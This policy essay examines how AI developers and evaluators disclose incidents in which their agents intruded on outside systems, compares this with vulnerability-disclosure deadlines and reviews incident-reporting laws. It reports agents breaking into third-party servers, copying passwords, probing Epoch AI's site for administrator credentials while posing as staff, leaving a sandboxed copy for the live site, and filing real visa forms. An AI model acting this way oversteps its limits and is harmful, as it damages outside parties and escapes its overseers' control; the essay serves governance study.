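How soon a laboratory notices an incident also depends on what it chooses to monitor. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes emails in which two employees told top executives, months before the Hugging Face intrusion, that the newest models lacked appropriate monitoring during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees are anonymous, but the reporters saw the emails. If this account is right, OpenAI detected the intrusion late partly because its executives put the release schedule ahead of monitoring.

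Late detection was a familiar problem before that summer. In February, The Future Society (2026), a non-profit that works on AI governance, published a report that listed it among the main findings of its Athens roundtable.

### Depending on an evaluator

A developer that hires an evaluator does not build the test environment and may not know which parts of it are real. Irregular gave the models a fictional company name, and its usual background check missed that the name matched a real domain. A developer reading the transcript would see its model attack the named target and could easily assume the exercise was going as planned.

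Anthropic found its three incidents by searching its own transcripts, without being alerted by the evaluator, Irregular. Laboratories that relied on Irregular started searching later, which may explain why OpenAI, Meta and Google learned of their incidents only after Anthropic had. But that reliance cannot explain why Google stayed silent after late July, when, according to Irregular, it already had the facts.

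An evaluator also has reasons to leave disclosure to its client. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess, and possible conflicts of interest. AISI, a public body with its own duty to explain its actions, published a week after detecting its incident, while Irregular waited for its clients.

### Whether somebody else already knew

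OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role in the Hugging Face intrusion secret. By the time it published that role, Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and found the name of an OpenAI server. *The Courtesy Regime*, an essay on the case, rightly credits OpenAI with moving quickly once it understood what had happened and with publishing more technical detail than most organisations would have.

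A similar coincidence occurred two weeks later, when OpenAI acknowledged the AISI and Irregular cases on the same day that AISI published its own account, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI had known about the Irregular case for six days and the AISI case for one. It may simply have wanted to announce both together.

The wiki episode fits the pattern better. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks and kept it quiet while dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. A spokesperson said the legal team had not discouraged an investigation. OpenAI acknowledged the episode a day after the researchers' report.

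Anthropic is the clearest exception, because it disclosed its three incidents from Irregular's tests when nobody outside knew of them. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), it did the same in October. An Anthropic model had been told to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form, but used the real form when the copy failed to load. In May and August, the model filed 20 incomplete applications, none of which the State Department processed. Anthropic itself reported this to the government.

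Apart from Anthropic's cases, whether outsiders knew about an incident predicts the order of the table about as well as how the developer classified it, and the two factors are hard to separate with so few cases. Most of the events that OpenAI handled as research were ones that nobody outside the company had seen. Google's case is more informative because the model entered other companies' systems. The outsiders who knew (Irregular and, at some point, the three companies) said nothing in public, and Google did not disclose the incident until a journalist found out.

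### When silence counts against a firm, and when it does not

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of a well-known economic argument that firms will disclose bad news without being forced to. Suppose five laboratories have had zero, one, two, three and four intrusions. Outsiders know the five numbers but not which laboratory has which. If every laboratory stays silent, outsiders will assume each has had two, the average.

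The laboratories with zero and one incidents can then improve their reputations by publishing. The three that remain silent average three incidents, so the laboratory with two now gains by publishing. That raises the average to 3.5, so the laboratory with three publishes too. Only the worst is left, and everyone can work out that it has had four. Economists call this process unravelling. It requires that outsiders can check what a firm discloses, that disclosure costs little, and that everyone knows each firm knows its own number.

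Ronald Dye removed the last condition in 1985. In his model, some managers have no information and cannot prove that they have none. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for one who has no information.

In a hypothetical group of 100 laboratories, 60 have searched their logs and 40 have not, and one in five in each group has had an intrusion. Of the 60 that searched, 48 found nothing and announce it, while 12 found an intrusion and stay silent. Outsiders therefore see 52 silent laboratories, made up of those 12 and the 40 that have not searched, 8 of which have had an intrusion without knowing it. The chance that any silent laboratory has had an intrusion is 20 in 52, or 38%. Disclosing an intrusion raises that to 100%, which gives a laboratory a reason to stay silent. If 90 of the 100 had searched, the chance for a silent laboratory would be 20 in 28, or 71%, and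 silence would protect it much less.

AI laboratories in 2026 roughly fit Dye's model. Anthropic did not know about its incidents until it looked for them, and OpenAI still had much of its data to search, so "we did not know" was often believable. In Buie-Moltz (2026), *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, the business professor Chris Parker compares the laboratories' position to product recalls, where a company may discover a defect that its customers and the regulator cannot see.

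### The price of waiting

A laboratory that knows about an intrusion has to compare the cost of disclosing it now with the chance and cost of exposure later. Suppose disclosure now would cost $4 million in lost business and staff time, and exposure later would cost $12 million because the laboratory would also have to explain its silence. Waiting is then cheaper for the laboratory, on average, whenever the chance of exposure is below one third.

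If nobody outside the laboratory can read the logs that contain the traces, the chance of exposure might be 10%. Silence then has an expected cost of $1.2 million, and a laboratory that considers only its own finances will keep quiet. If the affected party has already found one of the laboratory's servers in its own records, the chance might be 95%, which raises the expected cost to $11.4 million, and the same laboratory will publish at once.

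This calculation leaves out the firm whose passwords the agent copied. Suppose that firm would lose $6 million if nobody warned it. In the 10% case, silence would then cost the two companies about $7.2 million together, compared with $4 million for disclosure, but the laboratory would pay only $1.2 million of that. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues for mandatory incident reporting partly because companies may be reluctant to disclose serious events voluntarily. Fear of punishment gives laboratories another reason not to disclose now.

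Outsiders who search for incidents can make them harder to keep secret. In September, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used the public records of a web-scanning service and a Portuguese web archive to trace what appeared to be AI agents probing government sites (*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*). They found two crude and unsuccessful hacking attempts, and no case in these records of agents reaching non-public information. A laboratory has less reason to count on secrecy when its agents leave traces in such records, but it may still have good reason to when an agent has used a stolen password on a private server.

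### How investors reacted to hidden cyber-attacks

Some evidence suggests that firms do make this kind of calculation. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared cyber-attacks that listed companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% when a company disclosed an attack itself, and by about 3.6% in the month when an outsider uncovered a withheld attack.

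Amir and colleagues interpret the fivefold difference in damage between hidden and disclosed attacks mainly as a sign that managers withhold the more severe ones. Severe attacks would have hurt the share price more even if disclosed, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference is a penalty for concealment. Amir and colleagues also estimate that managers tend to disclose once investors already put the chance of an attack at about 40%, which fits both Dye's model and the Hugging Face case.

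The data omit attacks that nobody ever discovered. The withheld attacks in the sample therefore look worse than withheld attacks in general if the missing ones were mostly minor, but less severe if companies hid the serious ones more carefully. The study also applies only indirectly to AI, because its firms were victims of an attack, whereas an AI developer is responsible for the intruder. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares in the summer of 2026, so no market price could react, although Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October.

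A follow-up by Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) is more directly relevant to how to write a rule. It found that managers were less likely to trade on information about an attack before disclosing it when state law clearly required them to report it. They were inclined to trade on what they were withholding when the duty to disclose depended more on their own judgement, apparently because a vague threshold left them room to serve themselves.

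### What OpenAI promised in September

OpenAI introduced a voluntary procedure on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee may flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review. Fried and Sabin describe the three tracks into which the teams sort cases:

- Cases ready for disclosure, which OpenAI will publish within six business days.
- Cases that need a minor investigation, which it will publish within twelve business days.
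- Cases that need a larger investigation, generally complex ones that involve third parties. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that these have no fixed timetable.

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, although it can hold back details because of security, legal or responsible-disclosure obligations. Employees who think a case should be public but are overruled can take it to senior leadership. OpenAI says the procedure favours transparency even when an incident's importance is uncertain, and that it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators.

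Under the procedure, the cases OpenAI published that day would have come out much earlier. If someone had flagged each case on the day it was discovered, the count had started then, and each had needed a minor investigation, the cases found on 25 May would have been public by 10 June, more than three months earlier than they were. The case of 9 July would have been public by 27 July, and that of 9 August by 25 August. If the count starts only when the teams have assigned a case to a track, these dates could be later by however long the sorting takes.

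The procedure commits OpenAI to much less for intrusions. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that the Hugging Face case would have gone into the large-investigation track, which has no deadline. Most intrusions will probably go there too, because an intrusion by definition involves a third party. The firm deadlines therefore apply mainly to misbehaviour inside OpenAI's own systems, rather than to cases in which somebody outside is waiting for a warning. OpenAI published its part in the Hugging Face intrusion after one day and the case it learned of from Irregular after four business days, so the procedure would not have sped up either disclosure.

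The wiki incident is the hardest to assign to a track. If OpenAI learned of the posts on 21 June and put the incident on the twelve-day track, it would have published by about 8 July, nearly two months before the researchers did and three days before the agents entered Hugging Face. But because the wiki belonged to someone else, OpenAI could equally have chosen the track with no time limit.

Escalation by staff helps when middle managers are the obstacle, but in the exchange Frenkel and colleagues describe, the employees had already written to top executives, who turned them down.

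OpenAI's older policy for flaws it finds in other companies' software has no fixed deadline either. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI reports flaws to the vendor privately and usually publishes them only with the vendor's consent. It may publish without consent in some circumstances, for instance if there is credible evidence that someone is exploiting the flaw. If an agent breaks into a company through an unknown flaw, two OpenAI procedures could therefore apply, and neither sets a deadline.

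### Anthropic, Google and Meta

The other three laboratories have no known equivalent of OpenAI's six and twelve days. Their public commitments mostly concern oversight. All three signed the White House accord of 29 September, as did OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. NPR describes pledges to monitor what AI systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Neither pledge sets a deadline for telling an affected party about an intrusion.

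An older agreement, made through the industry's Frontier Model Forum, covers sharing information about exploitable flaws, threats that involve unauthorised access to frontier models, and capabilities that could do large-scale harm, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). An agent that breaks into an outsider's server does not clearly fall into any of these categories, though the flaw it used might. The institute found the details of how the agreement works in practice unclear.

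Anthropic went further in September, promising to embed outside evaluators in the company with employee-level access, and OpenAI said it would match this. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

The terms for one of them, Apollo Research, address the problem in Dye's model. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers would then know that OpenAI had declined to answer, and could no longer assume it had nothing to report. Apollo's assignment is to study whether models work covertly against their developers, so these terms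 help only indirectly with intrusions.

### Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs

In October 2026, both sides of an incident published their accounts, although no law required them to. Trajectory Labs, a small evaluator, was testing whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It told the agents to find the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and never to give up. The problems supposedly came from FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and the agents searched for the answers on Epoch's live website.

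TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* gives the sequence of events. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's website for administrators' passwords and evaluation logs. Epoch noticed and set up a decoy address and a way for the agents to message its staff. Within three hours it received 36,411 requests and 487 messages, some of them from agents posing as Epoch employees. Trajectory discovered the activity when it reread the transcripts, and told Epoch the next morning. The two agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. On 23 October, some agents worked out that they were on a copy and went back to the real site. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* confirms that nobody accessed private data.

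Trajectory identified the agents as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch did not independently verify that identification. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that Google was told, but it is not known whether the company improved its protections.

Trajectory and Epoch both published their reports on 13 November, 24 days after the first probes, according to Neely (2026) in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*. Trajectory described its own failures, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Neely thinks each organisation was candid more because it knew the other would publish than because of any law. He concedes that two reports are thin evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. Epoch had also caught the agents in the act, so Trajectory could hardly have stayed silent for long.

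Epoch proposed three standards for evaluators: informed consent before a test, active monitoring while it runs, and full reporting afterwards. Monitoring would help an evaluator notice an intrusion sooner, and full reporting would leave it less room to decide that an event was only a research finding. Consent would also help, because an owner who knows about a test can watch for it and will know whom to ask. However, the standards as Neely summarises them set no deadline in days. An evaluator can also seek consent only from the owners of systems it expects its agents to reach, and Irregular did not know that the company its models attacked existed.

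## How deadlines work for software vulnerabilities

Epoch's standards set no deadlines in days, but such deadlines have been routine for software vulnerabilities for a quarter of a century. In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced on a security mailing list that it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the initial report, whether or not the vendor had a fix. Google Project Zero, a team of researchers who look for flaws in widely used products, sets a 90-day deadline. Both deadlines apply to the same sequence of steps, and a case from the autumn of 2026 provides dates for most of them.

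### The PHP flaws, from report to publication

PHP is an open-source programming language, and by some estimates about 70% of websites use it. The non-profit foundation that oversees it had known since 2024 of a weakness in the language's core, but had not found a way to exploit or fix it. At the foundation's request, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's models on 30 July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that a Calif researcher found an exploitable flaw on 11 August and that OpenAI's researchers found it later that day. Wiz, a security company that Google owns, independently found and reported that flaw and a second one, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*.

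After receiving a report, the vendor acknowledges it, confirming that it has reached someone who will deal with it. The foundation had asked for the audit, so nobody had to press it for a reply. Finders who send unsolicited reports often do have to press for one, so some vendors state how soon they will reply. OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge reports about its own products within three business days.

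The vendor then has to confirm the flaw is real and judge how serious it is. If the finder has asked CERT/CC for help, CERT/CC also tries to verify the report. It may turn down even a valid report because the flaw is minor or its staff are short of time, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. Each of the PHP flaws, by contrast, scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity because an attacker could use it to run code on a server without logging in.

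The whole response took about two months, which OpenAI attributed to the major changes PHP's engine needed. Patching the language itself was also not enough. A distributor that packages PHP may have to adapt the patch for older releases, a hosting company may want to test it on its servers, and a security company can write firewall rules that block the attack. These organisations need early warning so that they are ready when the vulnerability is disclosed. OpenAI, Wiz and Cloudflare helped prepare such protections for PHP, and OpenAI and its partners brought in CISA and other government bodies.

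The maintainers planned to publish on 22 October. Details leaked on the 20th, so they released the patches on the 21st, 71 days after Calif's discovery. Exploit code was already circulating that day. The National Security Agency advised companies that could not patch at once to take their systems offline, and some European government sites did so, according to DT Next's *AI Discovered a Critical Security Flaw Underpinning Websites*.

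Some attackers may have known about the flaws earlier. DonanımHaber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zekâsı, PHP'deki kritik açığın bulunmasına yardımcı oldu* reports Amazon's statement that one of its research systems had detected attempts to exploit the flaws before they became public. It is unclear whether they came before the leak or in the few hours between the leak and the release.

### The main windows and what starts them

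A 45-day window starting on 11 August would have ended on 25 September, nearly four weeks before the PHP patches came out. A 90-day window would have ended on 9 November, 19 days after the patches.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets the 45-day deadline and counts it from the initial report. CERT/CC's guidance for vendors instead counts from its first attempt to contact the vendor. The two dates should be close, since CERT/CC forwards reports as soon as practical, but the difference matters when a vendor is hard to find. Under either rule, the 45 days run even if the vendor ignores CERT/CC's messages.

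Project Zero's 90 days also run from the report to the vendor. In 2021 the team added 30 days for users to install the patch (Paganini, 2021, *Google Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure policy moving to a “90+30” model*). A vendor that fixes a flaw on day 60 can expect the technical details to appear around day 90, and one that fixes it on day 89 can expect them around day 119. A vendor with no fix by day 90 loses the extra 30 days, so it has a reason to finish just before the deadline rather than just after.

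Both organisations move faster when attackers are already using a flaw. CERT/CC decides case by case how much to shorten its schedule. Project Zero's 2021 policy gave vendors seven days to fix such flaws. If a vendor met that deadline, users again had 30 days to install the fix.

In July 2025 Project Zero began publicly announcing each flaw within about a week of reporting it (Willis 2025). The announcement names the vendor and the product and gives the date of the report and the date the 90 days expire. The team holds back all technical details until the deadline. The change addresses what Willis calls the upstream patch gap, in which the maker of a component has a fix but the companies that build the component into phones or other products have not yet adopted it. Those companies can now see that a fix is on its way and ask for it.

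| Policy | What starts the window | Ordinary window | If attackers are using the flaw | If there is no fix in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Initial report, or first attempt to contact the vendor | 45 days | Shorter, case by case | Normally publishes anyway |
| Project Zero, technical details | Report to the vendor | 90 days, plus 30 after a timely fix | 7 days, plus 30 after a timely fix | Publishes on the last day |
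| Project Zero, existence of the report | Report to the vendor | About a week | No separate rule known | Not applicable |
| OpenAI, flaws in others' software | Nothing | None | May publish without consent | May publish if the vendor does not act |

Under all of these policies, the period starts when a flaw is reported, whether or not the flaw has caused damage. A flaw that nobody has ever exploited gets the same initial 45 or 90 days as one used in a major theft, though evidence of attacks shortens the period. In incident-reporting terms, these rules are event-based, and the event is the report.

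### When the vendor misses the date

CERT/CC tells the vendor its plans before it publishes and will negotiate the date. If the vendor disputes the technical assessment, CERT/CC posts the vendor's statement alongside its own. If a vendor never replies, some finders warn it and then publish their own advisory instead of asking a coordinator to step in.

CERT/CC's 45-day deadline is best understood as a strong default, although its policy uses the word "regardless". CERT/CC extends the period when a fix requires changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system, and it does not publish every report it receives. Project Zero allows itself less discretion. When a deadline passes without a fix, it moves the report to a public list of overdue cases, where the report stays until the vendor fixes the flaw.

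### Why vendors patch too late without a deadline

A vendor pays its own programmers to fix a flaw, but its customers suffer most of the losses if someone exploits it. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, built an economic model around this mismatch. A public body such as CERT/CC first chooses T, the number of days for which it will keep the flaw secret. The vendor then chooses τ, the day on which it releases a patch. Three other quantities determine the outcome:

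- C(τ) is the vendor's cost of making the patch. It falls as the vendor takes longer, because rushed work is expensive.
- L(τ, T) is the users' loss. It grows with every day without a patch, and grows faster once the flaw is public.
- λ is the share of the users' loss that the vendor bears itself, for instance because customers leave. It lies between 0 and 1.

The vendor chooses τ to minimize C(τ) + λL(τ, T), but the best τ for society minimizes C(τ) + L(τ, T). Because λ is less than 1, the vendor gives too little weight to each extra day of exposure and patches too late.

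To illustrate the effect of a deadline with invented numbers, suppose a patch costs $3.6 million divided by the number of days the vendor takes, so a patch in 60 days costs $60,000 and one in 120 days costs $30,000. Until the patch arrives, users lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $8,000 a day once it is public. The vendor bears a quarter of users' losses.

| Publication | Day of the patch | Cost of the patch | Users' loss | Total |
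|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| Day 60 | 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Day 20 | 42 | $85,000 | $199,000 | $284,000 |

With no deadline, the vendor takes 120 days to release a patch, because working faster would cost it more than it would save on its quarter of the losses. If the flaw will be published on day 60, each day of delay after that costs the vendor eight times as much, so it patches on day 60. That date is also best for everyone combined, and the vendor would have chosen it without a deadline if it had borne all the losses. A 20-day deadline backfires because meeting it would cost the vendor $180,000. The vendor patches on day 42 instead, leaving users without a fix for three weeks after attackers learn of the flaw.

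The general result in Arora, Telang and Xu is similar. The vendor typically patches later than is best for society, and the public body does best by shortening the secret period to hurry the vendor, sometimes until the patch and publication coincide. A longer period does not always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, the public body can publish sooner, though this may leave the remaining users worse off. PHP had both kinds of user, because only some organisations could do without their servers for a day and take them offline.

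In this model, a deadline works only if the vendor believes it will be enforced. If a public body granted every request for more time, the result would soon be the one in the first row of the table. This is a good reason for Project Zero to keep its 90-day deadline rigid, even though a more flexible rule would suit some flaws better.

### How quickly vendors patch

Two of the model's builders also helped test part of it on real vendors, in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). The study combined records from CERT/CC with those of SecurityFocus, a site that published vulnerabilities. It estimated that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. For a vendor with a steady 1% chance of patching on any given day, that would cut the average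 wait from 100 days to about 40. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster than mild ones, and open-source projects patched faster than closed-source companies.

These records date from the early 2000s, when vendors had far less practice at patching and few products updated themselves. The flaws that became public early were not a random sample, so some of the difference may come from the flaws themselves and not from the publicity. The study also measures what happened after publication, while a deadline is supposed to work mainly beforehand, through the threat of publication. The finding does show that vendors can patch faster when they have to, which is an assumption of the model.

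The public tracker in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* has more recent figures. By 3 November 2026, vendors had closed 57 of the reports the team made that year, in a median of 42 days. This median understates how long vendors take, because quick fixes enter the list sooner than slow ones, and another 44 reports were still open and within their deadlines.

It is fairer to count only the 46 reports whose 90 days had already run out. Vendors closed 37 of these (80%) in time and three late, and six were still open. The median for this group is about 70 days. Vendors closed 15 reports between day 70 and day 89, but only three in the two weeks after the deadline, between day 94 and day 101. Vendors working towards a date would produce this pattern, but regular patch schedules might produce something similar, and there is no comparable group of reports without a deadline.

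The averages hide large differences between vendors. FreeType, an open-source font renderer, dealt with each of its four reports within four days. Samsung's semiconductor division took 89 and 94 days to deal with its two. Google employs the finders, but it also sometimes misses their deadline. Five of the six overdue reports concern its Android and Pixel products, and the two oldest had been open for 231 days.

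The sample is small, and it is not typical of software in general because Project Zero chooses its targets. The 46 reports are also not independent tests, because vendors often fix several flaws in one update, as Adobe did with four on 14 June. A fix does not necessarily mean that users are protected. The tracker has a column for the first date on which a user's device was known to be safe, but that date is unknown for 46 of the 57 closed reports.

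### Do fixed dates help attackers?

The most common objection to a fixed deadline is that publishing an unpatched flaw shows attackers where to look, though this matters less if they would have found the flaw anyway. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which models a contest between vendors, users and a hacker, concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for unknown flaws with little effort. Secrecy does not protect users for long in that case, but when searching is hard, disclosure reveals a flaw the hacker might never have found.

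AI models are making the search easier, and by this reasoning that strengthens the case for disclosure. For two years, PHP's maintainers could not find a way to exploit the weakness in their software. Then Calif and Wiz, working separately, each found a way. A criminal group with a similar model could presumably have done the same.

CERT/CC argues that finders who see no responsible way to publish often do so on their own to force the vendor to act, frequently with working exploits and before the vendor has had a fair chance to respond. When it introduced its 45-day deadline, it said it would continue to withhold exploit code, Government Technology reported. This lets users learn that they are at risk without giving attackers a finished tool. But a description may be enough for a skilled attacker, and OpenAI warns that even limited details can reveal a flaw.

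Waiting for a patch does not remove the problem either, because attackers can compare the old and new versions, work out the flaw and attack users who have not yet updated. Any fix to widely available software carries this risk, with or without a deadline. Project Zero withholds its written explanation for 30 extra days while users update, which mainly protects them from attackers who cannot work out the flaw from the patch alone.

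The objection that some fixes take longer is harder to answer. A 45-day limit in 2024 would have made PHP's weakness public when nobody knew how to repair it. It might also have brought in someone who could, or drawn attention to a problem that instead went unsolved for two years, but there is no way to know. CERT/CC makes exceptions for standards and operating systems, recognising that the work can be slow through nobody's fault, although each exception gives vendors a reason to ask for another. Publishing early that a report exists is the better compromise, because it puts some pressure on the vendor from the first week and attackers learn little more than the name of a product.

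Willis also expected that early notice to bring unwelcome attention to vendors that nobody downstream depends on, since only they can fix the flaw. He judged that such vendors were now a minority of those who receive Project Zero's reports, and that one simple policy for everyone was worth the inconvenience.

### More flaws than maintainers can fix

A deadline for each flaw depends on the vendor being able to start work when the report arrives, and some projects no longer can. The Hacker News (2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI have left maintainers with more bugs than they can verify and patch, so the bottleneck is now fixing flaws rather than finding them. If a small project can repair two flaws a week and receives 60 reports on the same day, it will have fixed about 26 when the 90 days end, and the other 34 will become public unfixed.

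Large companies also have to handle many reports at once, though they have more staff to do it. Apple had received 33 of the 44 open reports in Project Zero's tracker, including nine on a single day in October.

Attackers have become faster too, which is a reason not to lengthen the windows. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, told AFP in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that a demonstration of how to exploit a flaw used to take a month or two to appear, and another month or two to reach criminals' toolkits. He says this process now takes hours or days. Daniel also estimates that attackers exploit 5% or 6% of vulnerabilities, and he sees no sign of an increase. At that rate, three or four of the 60 flaws in the example would lead to attacks, so the order in which the maintainers fix the flaws matters more than the average time they take.

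AI can also help with the repairs. In June 2026 OpenAI announced in *Daybreak* (2026) that its models had found and patched critical flaws in major browsers and in operating systems such as FreeBSD and the Linux kernel. In its programme for open-source projects, described in *Patch the Planet*, security engineers check the models' findings before maintainers see them, then help to write and test the patches. If programmes like this halved the work on each flaw, the small project could fix about 52 of its 60 flaws within the same 90 days. That would probably help its users more than a longer deadline.

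### OpenAI's five stages

After the PHP release, OpenAI proposed a procedure for critical flaws in software that many products share. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* sets out its five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
2. The organisations most affected, such as distributors and hosting providers, get a head start.
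3. The responders bring in governments.
4. Once the fix and the plans for disclosure are settled, the maintainers inform a wider circle of distributors, providers and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the responders publish guidance and keep helping operators to install it.

Whether an organisation hears about a flaw early depends on whether it protects others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can keep the information safe. The maintainers make the final decision. The plan also calls for a review of the timetable if the flaw leaks, attackers begin to use it, a public patch reveals it, or slow repairs are putting users at greater risk.

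The plan does not set a number of days. Instead, OpenAI asks maintainers, researchers and operators how long disclosure windows should run and how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of a leak. As a rough calculation, if each organisation independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with 20 organisations and 63% with 100. PHP's embargo failed two days before its planned end, and it needed some luck to last that long. A long window is therefore hard to combine with wide early notice.

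### Developers' own policies for flaws their models find

Google and OpenAI differ on disclosure windows. Big Sleep, a joint project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero that uses AI to find vulnerabilities, joined Project Zero in 2025 in issuing early notices that announce Project Zero's 90-day deadline. OpenAI sets no fixed date. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), it called its approach "intentionally developer-friendly" and explained that it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to repair properly.

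That reasoning looks stronger after the events of 2026, given how overloaded maintainers have become. But following it removes the pressure the economic model depends on, even for well-staffed vendors that could meet a deadline. OpenAI can still apply some pressure. It may publish when a flaw is being actively exploited, when a vendor is unreachable or has not acted with appropriate diligence, when the law requires it, or when disclosure is essential to protect people or property. It may also report a flaw to CISA or a similar body without the vendor's consent. OpenAI decides when any of these conditions holds, so a vendor cannot know in advance how long it has to fix a flaw.

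A fixed deadline with a list of reasons for extending it would give overloaded projects the time OpenAI wants them to have, and every vendor would still know what to expect. CERT/CC has worked roughly this way since 2000. Google has also shown that a developer can apply a deadline to flaws its models find.

OpenAI's disclosure policy covers flaws in its own products. OpenAI asks outsiders who find such flaws to keep the details private while it works on a fix, and agrees a disclosure date only once a fix or a sufficient mitigation is in place. The policy excludes problems with a model's behaviour, such as users talking a model out of its safeguards, and refers those to other channels. A company that finds an OpenAI agent on its servers may therefore have nothing to report under this policy, because the agent could have used a flaw in the company's own software, and the problem on OpenAI's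 side was the model's behaviour.

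## Which incidents must be reported: tests of harm and tests of conduct

Whether OpenAI must report an agent's intrusion depends on how the law defines a reportable incident, not on the company's vulnerability policy. Most of the definitions that legislators had adopted by late 2026 apply once people or property have suffered serious harm. In October three US agencies published a definition based on the agent's conduct, but nobody has to use it.

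A Reuters explainer that CNA carried in September found no broad duty under US federal law for AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. A bill in Congress would require developers to report attempts to evade human oversight. All 50 states have laws on breaches of personal data, but Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that most of the reported intrusions exposed no such data.

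### "Critical safety incidents" in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Counsel Stack reproduces the statute's definition, which covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
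- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), the deception clause applies only if the deception also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This is the only clause that can apply before anyone has suffered harm.

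MultiState (2025) gives the threshold for a catastrophic risk as injury to 50 or more people or $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from particular kinds of conduct. According to ETO's *California SB 53* (2025), these include evading the control of the model's developer or user, and acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them. A California State Assembly committee analysis adds that a fall in share value does not count as damage. If an intrusion cost a company $5 million in repairs and $2 billion in market value, only the $5 million would count.

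Earlier versions of the bill were broader and close to an event-based rule, which legislators later replaced with a harm-based one. A press release from the California State Senate gave major cyber-attacks and loss of model control as examples of reportable incidents, without mentioning injury. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* identifies "death or bodily injury" as a late amendment to the clauses on model weights and loss of control. Without that amendment, a developer whose agents escaped a sandbox might have had to report a loss of control even if the agents damaged nothing.

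New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta report that both allow less time for reporting than California does but use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident. If so, the two laws will bring faster reports of deaths and injuries, but few if any additional reports of intrusions that hurt nobody.

### The EU's "serious incident"

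The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. As DLA Piper (2025) sets out, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
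- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Any one of them is enough, according to *AI Act incident notification*. The definition is broader than California's because it includes indirect harm and breaches of fundamental rights that injure no one. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so an agent that copied personal records might cause a serious incident even if nobody lost money. That would depend on which records the agent had reached, and the affected company may need weeks to find out.

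DLA Piper also reports industry criticism that many of the terms are vague or undefined. The Commission has drafted detailed guidance on serious incidents, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* points out that the draft covers only "high-risk" AI systems, which have a separate reporting duty. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models are more helpful. Fischer and Presta say these guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but are not binding.

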